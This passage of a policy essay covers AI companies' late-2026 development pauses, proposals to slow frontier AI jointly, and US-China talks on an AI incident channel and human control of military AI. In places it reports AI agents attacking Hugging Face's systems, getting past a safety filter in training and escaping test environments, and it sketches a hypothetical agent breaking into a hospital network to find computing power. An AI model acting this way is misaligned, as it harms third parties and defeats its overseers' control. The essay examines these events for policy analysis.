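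Neither company stopped releasing models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after classifying it as its first model with "Critical" cyber abilities, although the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI's most capable models were on hold. By late November, a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at the top of Artificial Analysis's rankings.

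### What the pauses say about competition

OpenAI stopped training even though Anthropic was a close competitor, and it held back a finished flagship model. The strongest version of the race argument, that competition makes it impossible for any company to stop, is therefore wrong.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Every pause followed an incident, and a company whose agents have just attacked a stranger's computers has reasons to stop that have little to do with caution, including lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution, because the company acted on its own test results before the public had the model. But those tests came after two months of bad publicity, and OpenAI might have interpreted the results differently without it.

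The August pauses also gave up little of the American lead, since two weeks is less than a tenth of the six to eight months by which Chinese models trail American ones. A company that stops for two weeks has shown that it will give up a small part of its lead, but not what it would do if safety required a six-month pause. The September pause had no fixed end and could have used up far more of the lead.

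These events also cannot show which rivals influenced the companies' decisions. The pauses were too short for a Chinese company to overtake, so they are not evidence of how the companies would behave if one were about to. Anthropic and Google, by contrast, could have gained from OpenAI's pause within weeks. A joint pause by all the large American developers, while Chinese companies continued development, would be a better test. If it ended early, Chinese competition would be the more likely reason.

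The incidents alone also do not prove that haste caused them. Engineers may isolate test environments badly when they are rushed, but they also make such mistakes when they have plenty of time.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

A joint slowdown would remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" the development of the most capable AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues assess the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress. They find good evidence that AI is progressing rapidly towards doing AI research by itself, but less evidence on how much this will speed up development or how dangerous it will be. If pacing becomes necessary, they would have governments set thresholds for such automation and then give companies incentives to move resources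 from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits would outweigh the harm from a badly designed law.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter and argued for slowing down as the head of an AI company. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also made him worry that a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety.

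Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own staff, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they regulate. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so the release of Opus 5.5 ten days later did not contradict him. However, the plan would be hard to contradict because it gives no number for how fast is too fast.

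Companies that want to take the second step and slow down together may need the government's permission, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would require government support.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all backed the essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Altman said pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. This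 partly supports his view, since Meta held back without an agreement. But Meta was behind the leaders, so its delay did little to slow the development of the most advanced models.

Others doubted the motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and describes a race for market share and investors' money. But he objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. A joint slowdown would tend to preserve its position. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is a better argument for letting governments set the terms than for going faster. It also applies less to the evaluators, because Anthropic will give up some secrecy to them whether or not anyone else acts.

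### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei wants AI companies in both countries to slow down, with Chinese companies slowing more. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his main measures: no sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, and action against unauthorised distillation. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also asked Washington to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. He expected these steps to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. American companies could then use part of that lead to work on safety without falling behind.

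Anthropic had already taken this position in May 2026, when it published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of holding such beliefs on faith and ignoring evidence against them.

ChinaTalk supports part of Amodei's reasoning, arguing that Chinese developers gain so much from following American ones that an American slowdown would slow them too. It estimates that American companies would lose some of their lead, but probably not all of it, if they had to use less computing power or less AI in their own research. If they instead kept developing at full speed but held finished models back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from those models, and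 the gap might not change much. These estimates depend on how much Chinese companies gain by following, which is poorly known.

Withholding models from customers shrinks the lead least, but it also does the least for safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and the one that got past OpenAI's filter in September was still in training, so withholding them from customers would have prevented neither incident. To reduce that danger, companies would have to slow down work inside their own laboratories, which would shrink the lead.

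Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. His third step needs China's agreement, and his chip measures give China a reason to refuse it. China reacted quickly, and mostly to the chip measures. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking to dominate AI, but it is less clear what the ministry was answering. Stan presents its remarks as a reply to Amodei, while KPBS presents them as a response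 to American accusations of distillation.

People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports objections from three Chinese experts. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic wanted protection from cheap Chinese open models. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow its development. State media chose these critics, but Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society in the United States, raised the same problem. If China has to cooperate on safety while losing access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

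The day after the essay came out, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had models that could find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex attacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. Chen and Amodei were worried about some of the same capabilities, but as in a typical security dilemma, each saw them as most dangerous in the other country's hands.

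Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept an agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to hold China back, which he calls "throttling", and offer to give up throttling in exchange for a deal that slows both countries. This would give China something to gain by agreeing, whereas the ban in Amodei's plan would not, because it stays in force either way. In November the Trump administration adopted Amodei's proposal to restrict renting chips abroad, the part of his plan most likely to annoy China. It had rejected the part that might have reassured China, his call for American companies to slow down.

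### Chinese companies' safety commitments

Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safety only if every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Those competitors could one day include DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, so the amount of restraint American companies have promised is affected by what Chinese companies promise and whether outsiders can check it.

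In May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a set threshold. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect data and be more open about their methods.

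The most detailed Chinese framework comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, rather than from any of these companies. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025, covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that copies itself, and sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models normally, but must add safeguards and limit access for yellow-zone models. For red-zone models, they must suspend development, deployment or both. On paper, this is closer to Anthropic's old pledge than Anthropic's current policy is. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models against the framework and put none in the red zone, so the rule has not yet required any developer to stop.

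Companies have been slower to write such rules for themselves. In December 2025 METR listed 12 companies with published safety policies for their most capable models. None was Chinese, although Zhipu had promised to have a policy by February of that year. DeepSeek published safety test results for R1 in the journal Nature in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model for download. Later that month CAISI reported that, when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, and DeepSeek has since replaced the model in question, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the choice of test.

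Safety practices vary among American AI companies as well as between American and Chinese ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the American companies xAI and Meta each received a D or D-minus.

A promise to pause also means less from a company that publishes its best models, as many Chinese developers do. OpenAI could stop using its most capable models in September because they ran on computers it controlled. Moonshot AI could pause its next model, but it could not stop people from using the copies of Kimi K3 they have already downloaded.

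## US-China agreements on AI, 2024 to 2026

A company can make promises only about its own models, so a rule that covers both OpenAI and DeepSeek has to come from their governments. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since 2024 and have agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that the two governments should keep talking about AI, and that each should warn the other of serious incidents. None of these agreements is a treaty or limits what either country may build.

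### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The White House called the talks "candid and constructive" and said American officials had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

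The leaders got further in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China published an equivalent passage, so both governments have publicly accepted the same idea. But they did so in separate press statements that nobody signed and that do not legally bind either leader's successors.

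The Lima statement is also narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" such a decision. The Lima statement would allow an AI system to analyse radar and satellite data and alert a president to incoming missiles, as long as the president decided how to respond.

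That gap could matter a great deal. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be far larger. An officer who had learned to trust a much more reliable system might have passed the warning on.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

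AI came up again at Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, where the two leaders agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments also announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by this, with the White House presenting a package of deals and China presenting a doctrine.

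Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, worked on an AI incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. Each government then published its own version of the result. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
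| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts are otherwise almost identical, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI instead of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's text never uses the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it, according to Reuters, but in effect declined to adopt it.

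Trump invented this usage because he dislikes the word "artificial", but "superintelligence" already meant AI far beyond human ability. Under that older meaning, a channel for "super intelligence incidents" could exclude an ordinary model that shuts down a power station. American officials plainly don't intend this, but a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could exploit any unclear word. "Incident" is also unclear, and Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither the kind of incident nor the kind of warning was specified.

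Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries work out shared terms for AI risks. This would require them to settle substantive questions. To define "loss of control", for example, they would have to agree on whether it includes an agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage.

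Trump did not plan to seek limits at the September talks. He wrote beforehand that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same. Xi said at the White House that AI development should always be "under human control".

### Whether the November exchange took place

The US and Chinese militaries' crisis-communication working group met on 2 and 3 November 2026, one of several US-China meetings that month. The group, which dates from 2020, deals with how commanders contact each other when ships or aircraft get into trouble. It would be a natural place to discuss an accident with a military drone, but it is not part of the AI dialogue and is not known to have produced any AI commitment.

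A week later, Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to use the AI dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying "we have begun that important work". He did not mention a session. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

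AI came up when Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, so both governments could say they had exchanged views in November as promised. But by late November there was no public sign of the working session on testing that Bessent had described. China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, another product of the 2026 summits, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An AI session would probably have been announced too. The officials may have met quietly, but more likely the session had not yet happened.

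### The Shenzhen understanding

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) gives the full remark.

Those are two different rules. The first would require a human to be involved when software chooses a delivery route for ammunition. The second would let AI act alone in anything short of a "major" action, and shooting down a single drone might not be major. The phrase "decisions that SI makes" is also odd, because if the AI makes the decision, it is hard to say what the human contributes.

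VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents the line about AI as Xi's own view. It does say that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so Chinese officials could have recorded a commitment on military AI in the same way if they had wanted to make one.

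Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. Xi has said similar things for months, and neither government is known to have denied the account. But an American official's summary on television is much weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments published. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the idea would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). On his trip to Shenzhen, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it".

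### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes onto the internet. Looking for more computing power, it enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and overloads a server, and doctors lose access to patient records for several hours. The hospital's engineers see a skilled intrusion from American-owned computers, which looks to them just like an attack by an American intelligence agency.

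The US government can explain what happened only if the company tells it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. US law is currently poorly suited to this. California's 2025 law gives companies 15 days to report an incident to a state emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the company might not have to report the Chengdu intrusion.

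China's government would probably hear about it sooner. Since November 2025, operators of China's most important networks have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. But those rules mainly apply to the victims of an attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent got into a Chicago hospital's network, it is much less clear that the company would have to report it to Beijing.

The governments also need a threshold for when officials should contact each other. Triolo suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and he also uses a hospital as his example. In the Chengdu case, Triolo's threshold would require the American side to send a warning as soon as it learned that the agent had got in, while Chan's would let it wait until the records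 went down.

Triolo's rule would leave more time to prevent damage, but it could produce many trivial warnings. AI agents had already attacked Hugging Face and probed American government websites by autumn 2026, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A reasonable compromise would be to report any access to hospitals, power grids and similar networks, and to report other intrusions only if they do real harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that touches the systems that control nuclear weapons.

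The warning could be short. The Chinese side would need to know when the agent escaped, which internet addresses it was using, how to block it and whether the company had shut it down. Someone would also have to be available to read the warning, and Triolo thinks technical staff in existing AI safety institutions could do this. The obvious choice in the United States is CAISI. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutions, not a government office, so a ministry would probably have to take part.

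A communication line between governments may go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers. An AI channel run by engineers might survive a political quarrel better than one between ministers, provided the engineers don't need a minister's permission for each message.

Protecting secrets is harder, because the Americans might have to reveal a software flaw that their own spies use to explain how the agent got into the hospital. The Chinese would have to describe the damage, and a foreign government would then learn where the hospital's defences are weak. The company would not want to hand over its model or the details of its test. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects such information. One solution is for each side to share only what the other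 needs to stop the agent and repair the flaw, and to leave blame for later.

The Chinese officials would also have to decide whether to believe the story, since a government that had attacked a hospital on purpose could call it an accident. A warning would be hard to dismiss as a cover story if it arrived before the hospital noticed anything, but it would do little to convince them if it arrived after China had complained. A few honest warnings about small incidents would make a later warning about a serious one easier to believe.

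All of this works less well for open-weight models. If a criminal runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 on rented servers and it breaks into the computers of the hospital in Chicago, Moonshot AI won't know to report it. China could use the channel to help find the culprit, but not to give a warning.

### Why human involvement is hard to define

Bessent's phrase would fit three kinds of human involvement in a military decision: a person could approve each strike, watch the system and be able to stop it, or set the rules beforehand and let the system pick targets within them.

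Official policies in both countries also leave room for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy does not require a person to approve each strike. In a 2022 paper to the UN, China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon would be unacceptable only if it was lethal, worked without any human intervention, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately and could develop beyond what its makers expected. The ban would not cover an armed drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch. Both governments could therefore honour the Shenzhen understanding without changing any of their weapons.

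Even a strict rule that a person must approve each strike can become a formality. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in the Gaza war had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed this account. The PLA has asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. If each aircraft needed one decision a minute, a commander approving every decision would have less than a second for each.

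Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. He also admits that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Writing such scenarios together would be a useful task for the new dialogue and would not require either side to reveal how its weapons work.

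### Why it is hard to verify

An inspector can check whether a missile silo is empty, but it is harder to check whether a drone waits for a person's approval, because that can depend on one software setting that its owner can change after the inspector leaves. Watching an exercise helps little, since an army can switch the approval step on for the day. A tamper-proof log of every approval would prove that somebody had pressed a button, but not that the person understood what they were approving, and no army would willingly show such logs to its main rival.

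The nuclear promise depends less on verification. Neither Trump nor Xi wants to let a computer start a nuclear war, so each has a good reason to keep the promise whatever the other does. In exceptional cases, a country with few warning systems might automate its retaliation because it fears a surprise attack, as the Soviet Union partly did. On the battlefield, however, waiting for a human takes time, and a side that secretly removed the human might win the engagement. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so verification matters much more.

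Civil-military fusion makes verification even harder. The PLA adapts DeepSeek's models, and the Pentagon buys access to commercial ones, some of which run in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Governments could write an agreement about dedicated machines at military bases, but an inspector checking whether a shared data centre was helping to plan air strikes would also have to look at the work of banks and hospitals. The companies would object, and the host government would suspect spying. Examining the model would not settle the matter either, because the same DeepSeek parameters can run both in systems that wait for an officer's approval and in systems that do not.

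Civil-military fusion would also complicate the incident channel. If the hospital in Chengdu kept its records in a data centre that the PLA also used, Chinese officials would have more reason to treat the intrusion as an attack on their armed forces and would be less willing to describe the damage. If the American company had a Pentagon contract, the officials would find it harder to believe that the intrusion was an accident.

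### Military AI summits and the United Nations

The United States and China have also had chances to make commitments at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States and about 60 other countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. The blueprint included the broader promise of human control over everything critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted the narrower version. China was apparently willing to make a promise about nuclear weapons, but on its own terms and directly to the United States.

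At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. Neither the United States nor China signed. This was a retreat for the United States, which had helped lead the earlier effort and had promoted its own declaration on military AI. China never joined that declaration.

At the UN, the two governments have cooperated mostly on civilian AI. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. Both resolutions left out military uses. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, and it defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover few real ones. The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough.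 In November 2025 it voted against a UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained.

China says the UN should be the main forum for governing AI, while Trump's officials reject international control of it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same contrast in Shenzhen. China's position sounds more cooperative and wins support from developing countries. It also carries little risk for China, because a UN agreement strong enough to restrict the PLA is very unlikely. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated in November 2026 that autonomous weapons should be banned. He had asked states for a treaty by the end of that year.

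### Talks between scientists

Scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. Chinese and Western researchers have met several times since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University convenes with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others. In Beijing in March 2024, more than two years before the attack on Hugging Face, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, they called for countries to prepare together for AI emergencies, an idea similar to the incident channel.

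The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also brought together former officials and scholars since 2019 to discuss military AI. The participants produced a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese, which would be a starting point for Liu Chong's proposal.

It is hard to tell how much such meetings influence governments. Participants can explore ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to make an offer, and some of them advise their governments afterwards. But the similarity between the Venice statement and the September agreement does not prove that one led to the other, because hotlines have been a familiar idea since the Cold War. The scientists also don't have to give anything up, so they can endorse a red line on self-improving AI much more easily than a government that thinks its rival is about to cross it.

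### Whether small steps can lead to larger ones

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the two governments can agree to. The record mostly supports him. The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden. The channel had no known staff or threshold two months after the leaders agreed to it, and the Shenzhen understanding is unwritten. The two governments have so far promised only things that each was willing to do anyway or that are too vague to violate.

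Other specialists hope for more, though not soon. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of CSET thinks the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Such a conversation would need very little trust. If China learned from it how American agents escaped their test environments, it could secure its own without relying on any American promise. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) call the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, but they wrote soon after the friendly summit in May.

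Past agreements only partly support the optimists. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty against most nuclear tests less than two months later. But fear after the Cuban missile crisis motivated both, so the hotline was probably not what made the treaty possible. In a closer but less encouraging precedent, Barack Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. They also set up a hotline for disputes about cybercrime. Chinese commercial hacking seems to have declined for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and no larger cyber deal followed.

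McGuire is probably right about the present, but the limit he describes could change. The talks have already survived the November chip rule, and a frightening accident could push the two countries toward agreements on AI, as the Cuban missile crisis pushed the US and the Soviet Union toward agreements on nuclear weapons. It would be unwise, though, to count on an accident that frightens people without killing many of them.

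The incident channel can be worth having even if it leads to no further cooperation, because one timely message about a hospital could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Whether it builds trust will depend on whether the governments use it. They could start by naming the offices that will answer and sending test messages, even without agreeing on what to call the technology. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
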